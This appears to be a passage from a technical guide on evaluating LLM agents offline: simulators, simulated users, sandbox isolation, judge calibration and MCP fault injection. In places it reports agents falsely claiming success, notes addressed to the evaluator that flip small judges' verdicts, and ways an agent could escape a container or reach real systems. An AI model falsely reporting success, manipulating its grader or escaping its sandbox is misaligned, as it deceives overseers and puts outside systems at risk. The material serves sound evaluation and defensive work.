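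Simple recordings also don't reflect the agent's own changes. After the agent moves the budget review, the recorded reply still shows it on Thursday. An agent that checks its work will think the move failed and try again, while one that doesn't check will stop and may pass. Recordings work better for lookups that the task can't affect, such as exchange rates or old documents.

A script can also stand in for the model. *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) describes a test harness that runs offline by default with scripted model replies. This tests the surrounding code, including the verifier, in seconds and without a graphics card. These runs don't measure how well a real model would choose its actions, and Vudathala keeps measurements of the code separate from measurements of the model.

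For web research, a tester can save a fixed snapshot of the pages. Zhu and colleagues built snapshots by downloading the reference sources supplied with two benchmarks and checking them by hand. They ran two models on each benchmark, once with live access and once with the snapshot, and scores were higher with the snapshot every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
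| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

The live runs ran into dead pages, sites that blocked automated readers, and pages so full of advertising that they used up the token budget. But the snapshot also made the task easier by changing what the agent could find and how the text looked. On BFCL, Qwen's average input fell from 126,900 tokens per task to 16,900. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't treat the gap between live and snapshot results as a measure of the web's unreliability. A snapshot is a stable basis for comparing two versions of an agent, but a poor guide to how either would do on the live web. An agent also fails if the page where it would have found the answer wasn't saved.

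### A simulated microcontroller

A simulator calculates its replies, so it can respond to actions nobody anticipated. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around a simulator. The agent writes firmware, the software inside a device, for the ESP32, a small microcontroller. The QEMU emulator runs the firmware on an ordinary computer, and a Python program simulates the equipment the chip controls.

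In the easiest of the five tasks, the agent's firmware controls the pump on a tank. It must turn the pump on when the level is below 30, turn it off when the level is above 80, and leave it unchanged in between. It must also turn the pump off if a sensor message is garbled or if no valid reading has arrived for more than a second. The simulator sends text such as `SENSE LEVEL 25`, and the firmware answers with text such as `ACT PUMP ON`. At each tick, the simulator advances the clock and recalculates the level from the inflow and outflow, so the tank keeps filling if the firmware never turns the pump off. Sensor readings recorded in advance could not respond to the firmware in this way.

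The simulator is deterministic, so differences between repeated runs come from the agent. The agent gets a plain-text description of the required behavior and, in the main condition, tools for building and testing its code. It then submits its work to a hidden evaluator, which runs unit tests and then the full simulation. García-Carrasco and colleagues require every hidden check to correspond to something in the description. They warn about "false greens", where the agent's own tests all pass because they cover only the obvious cases. For the tank, an agent might test levels below 30 and above 80 but not the range between them or the one-second limit.

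The study ran seven models on five tasks at four levels of feedback, repeating each combination three times. This gave 420 runs in total, or 105 at each feedback level.

| What the agent could use | Submissions | Passes out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | one | 37 |
| Its own tests | one | 39 |
| Its own tests, plus pass or fail from the evaluator | repeated | 48 |
| Its own tests, plus the evaluator's detailed errors | repeated | 56 |

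Self-testing hardly helped agents, but seeing the evaluator's errors helped a lot. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from 4 passes in 15 with its own tests to 10 in 15 with detailed errors. The gains from seeing errors came partly from real repairs and partly from extra submissions. Agents that see these errors score higher than those working from the description alone, which is a good reason to keep the evaluator hidden in an ordinary test.

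The results for individual models are less certain. In the main condition, gpt-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, the local Qwen3.5-27B passed 9, and gpt-5.4-mini passed 8. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that 15 runs per model can reliably detect only differences of roughly 44 to 49 percentage points or more, so the last two are effectively tied. The main condition allows one submission, but the 4B Qwen model averaged 12.7 hidden evaluations per run, which the paper does not explain.

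The simulation leaves out the device's electrical behavior. Real sensors give jittery readings, messages arrive late, and a chip can malfunction while it starts up. García-Carrasco and colleagues plan to test for these effects on real hardware. Until someone does, a pass in simulation shows only that the firmware's control logic works.

### Simulated users

In many tasks, the agent has to talk to someone, such as Maya, who might reply that she wants to keep 11:30 free for lunch. A script can play her part if the conversation can only go a few ways. For less predictable conversations, the harness uses a language model and gives it a goal, some facts, and instructions about when to reveal them. On a single machine, this is often a small open-weight model, and sometimes the same one that runs the agent.

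The simulated user makes mistakes that affect the agent's score. It may forget a constraint, agree to the wrong time or end the conversation early. If such errors make 5% of runs fail regardless of what the agent does, an agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time scores 76%. Errors can also raise the score, for example if the simulated user volunteers a fact that the agent should have had to ask for.

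Fault tests add a further problem, because an agent that runs into errors tends to have longer conversations. If the simulated user has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in each turn, about 6% of 6-turn conversations contain at least one, compared with about 11% of 12-turn conversations. The additional user mistakes lower the agent's score by about five points, but the drop appears to be caused by the fault.

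*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, uses a separate judge to evaluate the simulated user. The judge checks whether the user followed its script, introduced the planned changes and corrections, delivered the right images and sounded natural. The rubric is lenient. For example, a user that gives up early because of a perceived agent error still passes. That may be reasonable for a benchmark, but finding spoiled runs requires a stricter rule.

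Few error rates have been published for small local models that simulate users, so a tester should read a few dozen conversations from each condition and count the simulated user's mistakes. The user model's weights and precision should stay the same across conditions, as in the quantization study by Jang and colleagues. For fault comparisons, a scripted user is worth the extra work wherever the task allows one, and it doesn't take graphics memory from the agent.

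### Isolation

A model that can run commands may take unplanned actions, so the test environment has to limit the damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had allowed its models to reach the systems of real organizations. Isolation also protects the measurement. If the second run of the calendar task starts with the database from the first, the meeting is already at 11:30, and an agent can leave it there and send Priya a message. That run would fail a correct verifier that requires a change from Thursday, but pass a sloppy one that checks only the final time.

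Each run should therefore start in a fresh container or virtual machine. A container is a group of processes with its own file system and restricted access to the rest of the computer. It starts in about a second but shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let the agent escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is a stronger barrier, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. A container is usually enough for the calendar task, where the agent can call only three functions. A virtual machine is better for an agent that has a command line and reads hostile material.

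The environment should have no network access by default. Most agents still need to reach the model server, which may run on the same computer outside the container. Giving the container the host's whole network is an easy way to connect them, but it exposes every other service on the machine. The tester can instead allow only the model server's address and port, or keep the agent stack outside and run only the tools in the container, with no network access. The tester can check the setting by trying to open an outside website from inside the container before the first run.

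Commands often inherit passwords and access keys from the person who starts them, so an agent may find a working cloud key that has nothing to do with the test. The harness should start with no credentials and add throwaway ones that work only on the mock services, so that nobody has to change a real password if one leaks.

Files should be copied into the container and results copied out. Mounting a folder from the host is convenient, but it lets the agent edit or delete the originals. Mounting the container software's control socket is especially dangerous, because an agent can use it to start new containers with access to any of the host's files.

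The agent shouldn't have access to the verifier, the expected answers or the list of injected faults. After the agent stops, the harness can copy the database and run the verifier on the copy. A tester can easily leave an answer by accident in a test file, in the notes of a reference solution, or in an error message such as "expected 11:30". In the calendar task, the agent also shouldn't be able to open the database file directly, because it could then bypass the tools whose failures the tester wants to study.

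### What each kind of grader catches

Checking the final state is the best default because it doesn't depend on what the agent claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench trajectories for false success, where the agent says it finished but the records show it didn't. In domains where only the agent can change the records, 45–48% of failed runs were false successes. In telecom, where the simulated user can also act, the figure was 3%. Language-model judges were poor at spotting these cases. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many as the best judge for the same amount of human checking.

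Final-state checks miss harm done along the way. An agent could move Priya's other meeting and then move it back. The final tables would be correct, but a real calendar would have sent everyone two confusing notices. A trajectory rule can catch this by forbidding any call that changes a meeting other than number 12. Another useful rule requires the agent to read Priya's Friday calendar before moving anything. This catches lucky guesses and answers with no tool evidence behind them, a problem that also arises with MCP-Injector. Rules that require an exact sequence of calls are usually a mistake, because they fail an agent that sensibly requests the whole week's calendar in one call.

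A judge is useful for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether the message to Priya is clear and polite. Using one for everything can give up privacy needlessly. In *AgentFlux*, Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran local models with tools in containers, then had OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 grade 50 file-management tasks. They gave GPT-5 the correct state of the file system, so a local program could have compared the files instead.

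Human experts are still the standard for grading specialist work. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, Maurice and colleagues (2026) tested a maternal-health assistant that runs on an Android phone. A scripted benchmark with simulated actions tested how the model chose and reported actions, and clinicians graded 150 answers to medical questions. The answers averaged 3.80 out of 4, and 147 met the standard for acceptance. It would be hard to justify leaving this grading to a small local model when a missed warning sign could lead to a death.

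A judge that detects bugs doesn't help if nothing acts on its findings. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated quality gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had often detected the problems. Across 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or the order confirmation. Its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use any of the three scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent hung or broke a fixed rule.

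The judge's form should therefore have a place for each failure that matters, and the final grade should depend on those entries. One customer in the study asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm anyway. Grading that conversation requires checking the cart against the allergy, which a judge can't do from the last reply alone.

### Small local judges against human graders

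Several teams measured small open-weight judges against human labels in 2026. *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests agents' memory over long tasks, *ParaAgent* (2026) trains agents to call several tools at once, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares decision models with ordinary language-model judges.

| Study | Judge | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AMA-Bench* | Qwen3-32B | 300 answers, each with a reference answer | 92.7% agreement |
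| *ParaAgent* | Qwen3.6-27B | 100 reference trajectories | 89% agreement on quality, 76% on faithfulness, 78% on utility |
| Subramanian | Kev-4B | 313 pairs of chatbot answers | picked the answer that people preferred in 80.2% of pairs |

The highest figure comes from the easiest job, comparing an answer with a reference. Agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were good. If 89% of a set deserves a pass, a judge that passes everything reaches 89% agreement. The trajectories in *ParaAgent* were "gold" examples, so bad ones may have been rare. A much larger Qwen judge, with 235 billion parameters, did no better on quality there and scored only 83% and 81% on the other criteria.

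A single agreement figure also doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. Suppose 30% of an agent's runs succeed, and a judge passes 90% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones. The judge passes 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 41% of all runs, and about a third of those passes (0.14 / 0.41) are mistakes because failed runs far outnumber successful ones.

Agreement between human graders is also a useful baseline for a model judge. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), two people scored 48 samples of agents' work and came within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of them. The model judge, MiniMax-M2.7, came within 0.25 of their average on 68.8%. Some of the samples came from agents that also ran on MiniMax-M2.7, so the model was partly grading its own work.

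Agreement between model judges is a poor substitute for human labels, because two judges can make the same mistakes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open models with 27, 8 and 4 billion parameters to label about 280,000 responses across 15 benchmarks, and took the majority vote. Pairs of judges gave the same label only 36–53% of the time, and all three agreed on about 22% of responses. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the same 2,070 runs and ranked the agent configurations almost identically on task completion, although their absolute scores differed more. Neither study shows which judge was right.

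A small judge is much more accurate when it has a reference answer. On JudgeBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, Kev-4B was right 66.6% of the time without a reference and 88.0% with one. GPT-5.6 wrote those references, but a tester who works offline can write them by hand along with the tasks. Reasoning first also raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 65.6% to 84.0%, but the median judgment took 117 seconds on a shared laptop graphics processor, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. At 117 seconds each, grading 1,000 runs would take over 32 hours.

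Small judges can also be easy to manipulate. Subramanian took the wrong answer in each pair and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts and 32.2% of Kev-4B's, but at most 4.7% for five of the other decision models. An agent's final message can contain this kind of text even when the agent isn't trying to cheat, for instance because it copied the text from a web page. A judge should therefore be tested on such text before it grades messages that might contain it.

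Long trajectories may exceed a judge model's input limits. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) had judges evaluate whole recordings of agents using a computer, and several models, including open ones, returned errors about the request size, the number of images or the context window. The tester should count these errors separately, since the judge did not evaluate those runs.

### Correcting a score for judge error

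If the tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the average score. The true-pass rate is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that it passes. The observed score mixes the two:

observed = (true rate × true-pass rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-pass rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

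*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a local judge with a true-pass rate of 0.90 and a false-pass rate of 0.20 passes 55% of the calendar assistant's runs. The corrected pass rate is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50.

Now the tester injects faults, and the true rate falls to 0.30. Failed runs also become harder to recognize, perhaps because the agent now writes confident reports about work it couldn't do, and the false-pass rate rises to 0.35. The observed score is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.515. The true rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the judge's score has dropped by only 3.5. Correcting both scores with the error rates from the fault-free runs gives 0.45 for the fault condition, still a drop of only 5 points,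 so the tester has to measure the judge's error rates separately with and without faults.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that judge quality can shift like this in practice. The paper measures quality as the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. In math, it scored 0.64 and 0.67, respectively. The biology gap doesn't seem to be explained by the judge being related to Gemma 3 12B, since Mistral Large showed the same pattern. Using one calibration for both models could even give a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

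The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of runs that both people and the judge have graded. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in this sample. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

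Here p is the observed score over n runs, θ is the corrected rate, t and f are the true-pass and false-pass rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of runs that people labeled successful and failed. Dividing by (t − f)² greatly widens the interval when the judge is poor. For an example judge with a true-pass rate of 0.9, a false-pass rate of 0.3 and an observed score of 0.3, Lee and colleagues find that an interval less than 0.1 wide requires about 200 labeled examples, even with unlimited test runs.

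Suppose the calendar assistant has 200 test runs in each condition, and people label 50 successful and 50 failed runs for each condition. The formula gives a success rate of about 50% ± 14 points without faults and 30% ± 22 points with them. The 20-point drop has a margin of about ±26 points, so the tester couldn't be sure that the agent got worse. An error-free verifier would reduce that margin to about ±9 points with the same number of runs. Writing a few more lines of code to check the database is a much better use of time than labeling hundreds of runs.

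When a task can only be graded by a judge, people should also label runs from both conditions, without knowing the judge's verdict or which runs had faults. They should have the same evidence as the judge. The three experts in *MM-ToolSandBox* received the judge's instructions, the completion criteria and a list of the database changes, so disagreements couldn't come from differences in evidence. The sample should include plenty of runs that the judge passed, since only those can be false passes.

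The formula doesn't work for a judge that finds no defects because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, there is no signal to correct. If the judge passes every run, good or bad, its true-pass and false-pass rates are both 1, and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0.

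## Injecting faults into tool calls

Once runs without faults are reliable, the tester can start injecting faults into tool calls. This is usually done with a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and its tools and interferes with some of them. For example, a proxy can imitate a flight search timing out without any changes to the agent or the search. This is useful because testers can't make the real search time out on request.

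### How the proxy works

Many agents reach their tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common interface for tool calls. MCP-Injector, which Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) present in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, is a proxy for that interface. The agent connects to it as if it were a tool server, and it connects to the real server as if it were an agent. For each call, it observes the tool's name and arguments, decides whether to inject a fault, acts, and records the result. This simplified version works in a similar way:

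```python
rng = random.Random(7)                        # the seed
entry = None                                  # the fault now in force

def call_tool(name, args):                    # observe
    global entry
    if entry is None:                         # decide
        entry = rng.choices(profile, weights)[0]
    fault = entry
    fires = rng.random() < fault.activation
    if rng.random() < fault.release:
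        entry = None
    log.write(name, args, fault.name, fires)  # record
    if fires and fault.replaces_call:         # act
        return fault.reply()
    result = server.call(name, args)
    return fault.alter(result) if fires else result
```

The profile lists the possible faults, and the weights are their relative frequencies. If the airline agent searches for flights and the proxy draws an explicit error, the proxy returns an error message and never contacts the search server. If it draws a wrong value instead, it lets the search run and changes the fare in the reply. The proxy logs each fault before acting on it because a fault that blocks the reply would otherwise leave no record.

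The seed reproduces the same faults only if the agent makes the same calls in the same order. One extra call shifts every later random draw, so two agents with the same seed can get different faults. A tester can avoid this by computing each draw from the seed, the tool's name and the number of times the agent has called that tool.

MCP-Injector also tags its altered replies with a header so that logging software can distinguish injected faults from real ones. The tester should check that the stack doesn't pass this header to the model, because it might change the model's behavior.

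The proxy's design also determines whether the tool runs. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses six visible failures, such as timeouts and server errors, that prevent the tool from running, and three silent ones that change only the reply. The booking is therefore always unchanged after one of its timeouts. In a real timeout, however, the operation may have taken effect before the connection failed, as Woo and colleagues point out.

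### Six types of fault

MCP-Injector has six fault types. In the table, the flight search should return a list containing a 09:10 departure for 35 euros.

| Fault | What MCP-Injector does | What the airline agent might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Small corruption | slightly changes about 8% of the words | 09:10, 36 euros |
| Wrong value | replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | 09:10, 812 euros |
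| Invalid type | converts the reply to a type the tool's definition forbids | a single number instead of a list |
| Explicit error | returns an error message | "access denied" |
| Delay | waits 30 seconds | the correct list, late |
| No reply | never answers | nothing |

The boundaries between these fault types depend on the rest of the setup. Iannillo and colleagues chose a 30-second delay because the connection times out after 60 seconds, and a 70-second delay would have had the same effect as no reply. They also limited how many words they corrupted, because a reply with nearly every word corrupted would usually fail to parse and become an invalid reply.

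Random corruption imitates some real errors poorly. Iannillo's ChaosLLM, the earlier study of broken tools, tested each fault in 45 runs. Agents gave the correct answer in 37 runs when the tool's output was obviously garbled, but in only 20 when it was slightly wrong. They usually noticed the garbled output and solved the simple problems without the tool. With the small errors, they gave a confident wrong answer in 24 runs according to the results table, or 26 according to the text. MCP-Injector's "wrong value" fault may therefore be easier to notice than an out-of-date fare.

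Testers usually have to write realistic wrong data separately for each tool. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) asked five agent configurations for India's current population and replaced the tool's 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's altered reply gave the year as 2011, but three configurations reported the old figure as current. For the airline agent, a similar fault would be last week's fare with last week's date. MCP-Injector also has no faults for truncated replies, missing records or changes to a tool's field names.

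Different explicit errors need different responses from the agent. Woo and colleagues separate errors that a retry may fix, errors that call for different arguments, and errors the agent can't fix, such as a refused permission. Their fourth group, which includes missing files, has no single correct response. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), an offline benchmark, simple agents with repair rules recovered from about half of the timeouts but succeeded on none of the rate-limit and authorization tasks, a difference that a single "error" category would hide.

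The wording of an error message should also match how long the fault lasts. If the proxy returns "temporarily unavailable, please retry" for the whole run, an agent that keeps retrying is reasonably following the message.

### How long a fault lasts

A permanent fault, such as an expired access key, lasts until someone fixes it. A transient fault, such as a brief network problem, goes away on its own. An intermittent fault comes and goes, as when an overloaded server rejects some requests.

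The pseudocode represents permanent, transient and intermittent faults with two probabilities. Activation is the chance that the fault affects a call, and release is the chance that the proxy drops the fault after that call. A permanent fault has activation 1 and release 0, and a transient fault has 1 for both. An intermittent fault might have activation 0.5 and release 0.3. For the tool to work normally between faults, the profile also needs a "no fault" entry with activation 0.

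Whether a fault persists makes a large difference to the results. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects explicit errors into either the first call to a tool or every call. With the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 71% of tasks without faults, 60% with one-call errors and 30% with permanent ones. An agent can overcome a one-call error by retrying, but after a permanent error it has to use another tool or, if there isn't one, end the task sensibly.

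Faults that affect only one call can also make a weak defense look good. If an agent checks a suspicious fare by searching again, the second search returns the true fare and the check works, but a fault that lasts for two calls may make the second search appear to confirm the false fare. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a defense that re-checks results and then warns the agent. The paper included a two-call version of ToolMaze's silent fault, which required changing one line in the injector.

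### Building a fault profile from bug reports

A fault profile sets how often the injector draws each fault. Earlier tests such as ReliabilityBench also injected timeouts and rate limits, but Iannillo and colleagues tried to match the mix to faults that developers had reported. In September 2025, they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and downloaded up to 200 recent issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each. Merging related discussions and removing duplicates, build problems and non-English text left 57,240 threads.

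GPT-4o classified each thread by failure type and persistence, at a total cost of about $800. It found no failure in 42,411 threads. Iannillo and colleagues also dropped 1,005 failures whose type or persistence was unclear, which left 13,824.

| Fault | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small corruption | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Wrong value | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
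| Invalid type | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Delay | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| No reply | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |

Dividing each fault's count by 13,824 gives its weight. A permanent explicit error has a weight of 9,075 / 13,824 = 0.656, so the injector picks it in about two of every three draws.

To check the classification, two researchers labeled 117 threads by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The paper reports high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence. These figures appear to measure agreement between the two researchers. If so, they don't show how accurate GPT-4o was.

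The bigger problem is that the profile counts bug reports. Hardly anyone opens an issue about a flight search that fails once and works on the second try, but someone probably will if it fails every time. The real proportions could therefore be very different from the profile's 91.3% permanent faults and 0.75% transient ones. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the result a stress profile. They also note that 61.4% of 520 software faults from NASA space missions were reliably reproducible, which is still a majority but well below 91.3%.

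Other studies of MCP faults have the same bias because they also use GitHub issues. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) classifies 407 issues and recommends that developers check configurations, among other measures. A wrong setting typically stays wrong until someone changes it, so bug reports should capture this kind of fault well.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same 1,774 repositories as the MCP-Injector profile and shares several authors with it. It identifies 73 specific kinds of fault from a manual review of 833 confirmed fault threads. Six types can cover many of these, because different faults may give an agent the same error message. But some faults don't fit any of the six, such as a server that accepts a setting and then ignores it. The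 55 developers surveyed had experienced an average of 20 of the taxonomy's 27 subcategories, so the faults are evidently common, but the survey doesn't show how often they affect a given tool call.

The treatment of intermittent faults is also weak. Iannillo and colleagues derived the activation rates from the ratio of intermittent to permanent reports. For explicit errors, this gives 0.3 × 669 / 9,075 = 0.022, or about one failure in 45 calls while the fault is active. But the number of people who report intermittent errors doesn't measure how often such an error occurs once a server has the problem. The released injector also applies the rates differently from the formula's underlying model. When it drops an intermittent fault, it draws a new one from the profile, usually a permanent one, which makes intermittent faults even rarer.

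A company's own logs would be a better basis for a profile. They can show what share of calls fail, with which errors, and how many fail in a row. If there are no logs, the tester can choose a few plausible fault rates and report the results for each, without claiming that the mix is realistic.

### The MCP-Injector experiment

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on an Apple Mac Studio with 96 GB of memory. They ran each model in three agent stacks: LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK, and the MCP-Bench benchmark's planning agent, which writes a list of tool calls before running them. Each of the 25 tasks used a different MCP server, such as one for unit conversion, maps or weather.

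Every task ran under three conditions: without the proxy, with the proxy passing everything through, and with the proxy injecting faults from the profile. This made 2 models × 3 stacks × 25 tasks × 3 conditions × 3 repetitions = 1,350 runs. The runs took about 58 hours, and grading took another 18. GPT-4o mini, a cloud model, graded each completed run five times. Including reruns, the Mac ran for about 237 hours.

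With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop of 60%. Runs that timed out or crashed counted as zero, but they account for little of the drop. The agents usually still produced an answer, and among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%.

This drop is weaker evidence about recovery than it seems. Every fault in the profile applies to all of the agent's tools, and a permanent fault affects every call from the moment the injector draws it. In most runs, the agent therefore never had a working tool. The best an agent can do then may be to tell the user, but the judge gave little credit for that. In one maps task, the agent said that it couldn't reach the search tool and offered to try another approach, but it scored 0 on every measure.

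The drop also depended heavily on the task. Scores fell by 19% for unit conversion, which the models could do without a tool, and by 97% for a task about current trends in video games. The overall drop probably depends in large part on how many of the 25 tasks can be done without working tools.

### The pass-through control

The proxy could itself lower the scores, for example by slowing calls or changing the format of replies. To test for this, Iannillo and colleagues compared the pass-through condition with the runs without a proxy on three scores in each of the six combinations of model and stack. None of the 18 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call.

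That doesn't prove the proxy has no effect. With the smaller model in the MCP-Bench stack, all three scores were 0.27 to 0.45 points lower with the proxy, and one difference was at the threshold for significance. But the largest difference anywhere was 0.55 points, far less than the 4.85 points lost to the faults. Comparing the fault runs with the pass-through runs also removes any constant effect of the proxy.

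A pass-through control can't detect a bug that affects every condition, so reading trajectories is probably the only way to find one. For example, ToolMaze's harness ran only the first tool call in each reply but saved the whole reply in the conversation, so models later saw calls that had never run. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports finding and fixing this bug, then repeating the affected runs.

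### High scores without tools

Some agents scored well because they never called the tools, so the injected faults could not affect them. In one unit-conversion run, the larger model calculated every answer from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for appropriate tool use.

Iannillo and colleagues label a run "tool bypass" if it scores at least 4 for fulfillment and below 2 for tool use. They found 27 such runs among the 450 with faults and 21 among the 450 pass-through runs, so most of this behavior occurs even without faults. If all runs scoring below 2 for tool use get no credit for fulfillment, the drop in fulfillment increases from 58% to 63%.

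Bypassing the tool is harmless in a unit conversion that the model gets right. But if the airline agent gives today's fare from memory, the fare is invented, even if it happens to be close. A tester can prevent this by putting information in the test database that no model could know, such as made-up flights and prices.

Of the 450 runs with the fault profile, 55 never met a fault. In 29 of them the agent made no tool calls, and in the other 26 the injector drew an intermittent fault that never fired. Leaving them out increases the measured drop in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. But these runs are not a random sample. Their tasks already had lower scores without faults (7.61, compared with 8.15 for the rest), and whether an agent calls a tool is part of what the test measures. The main result should therefore include every run in its assigned condition, as Iannillo and colleagues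 do, with the number of unexposed runs reported alongside it.

### Model size and agent stack

The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is based on a comparison of the share of the fault-free score that each model kept. The estimated difference was close to zero (−0.009), but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so the experiment can't rule out a large benefit from size. For example, if the smaller model kept 40% of its score, the larger one could have kept anywhere from 1% to 77%.

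The comparison was also a poor test of model size in general. The two models come from the same family, and without faults their completed runs scored about the same (8.13 for the smaller and 8.37 for the larger), so the tasks barely distinguished them. With faults, the larger model finished fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), although this difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of its unfinished runs hit the 50-minute time limit, so a faster computer might have narrowed the gap. Its completed runs with faults scored higher than the smaller model's (3.68 compared with 3.26).

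The differences between agent stacks are suggestive at best. LangChain lost the fewest points. The MCP-Bench stack lost 0.93 points more than LangChain (interval 0.01 to 1.86), and the OpenAI stack lost 0.84 more, with an interval that includes zero. Iannillo and colleagues did not correct these comparisons for multiple testing and also call the effect suggestive.

The stacks also reacted differently to errors. After a fault, the MCP-Bench stack called a different tool 68% of the time, while the other two most often stopped and wrote an answer. Trying another tool is sensible when only one is broken, but here the same fault usually affected every tool. A profile that disabled one tool at a time could produce a different ranking.

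Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about short network problems or overloaded servers, which are probably the faults that a good retry policy handles best.

### Unequal exposure to faults

Many fault tests give each tool call a fixed chance of failing. Gaia2, for example, assigns each tool a random failure probability, according to Woo and colleagues. If each call has a 20% chance of failing, the probability of at least one fault in a run of n calls is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five calls and 89% for ten. An agent that checks its work makes more calls and so encounters more faults.

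Suppose two airline agents each encounter a fault on 20% of their tool calls, recover from half of those faults, and otherwise always succeed. Each call then has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 chance of causing no lasting harm. An agent that makes five calls per run succeeds in 0.9⁵ = 59% of runs, and one that makes ten succeeds in 0.9¹⁰ = 35%. The second agent appears much more fragile, even though both are equally good at recovering. It would fail more often in real use at that fault rate, so the scores are useful for choosing which agent to deploy, but they don't measure how well each agent handles an error.

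MCP-Injector exposes agents to faults unequally in a different way. It draws a fault at the first tool call of a run, and if the fault is permanent, it fires again on every later call. The MCP-Bench stack met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI, mainly because it made more calls. Most of these were repeats of a single fault, and among runs with at least one fault, having more didn't predict a lower score. Silent faults were also overrepresented relative to their weights. Permanent wrong values have a weight of 12.5% but made up 28.9% of all fired faults, because agents that received them tended to keep calling tools, while those that got error messages made fewer calls.

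Chen and colleagues also object that random faults mix skill with luck. An agent that retries everything looks robust if the fault happens to clear on the next call, while an agent that made a sensible choice can still fail if the fault persists. Their own random faults affect 40% of calls, with at most five per run and at most two in a row on the same tool, so an agent that tries each call up to three times will always get past the visible errors.

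To separate skill from luck, Chen and colleagues add two scenarios to the random faults. In the first, a tool stays blocked for the whole run, but another tool can do the same job. In the second, every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the problem over. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks using the original tools, and the success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Some of the smaller drops are within the noise. They used the second scenario only for training, because the existing benchmarks give no credit for stopping.

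### Placing a fault at a chosen step

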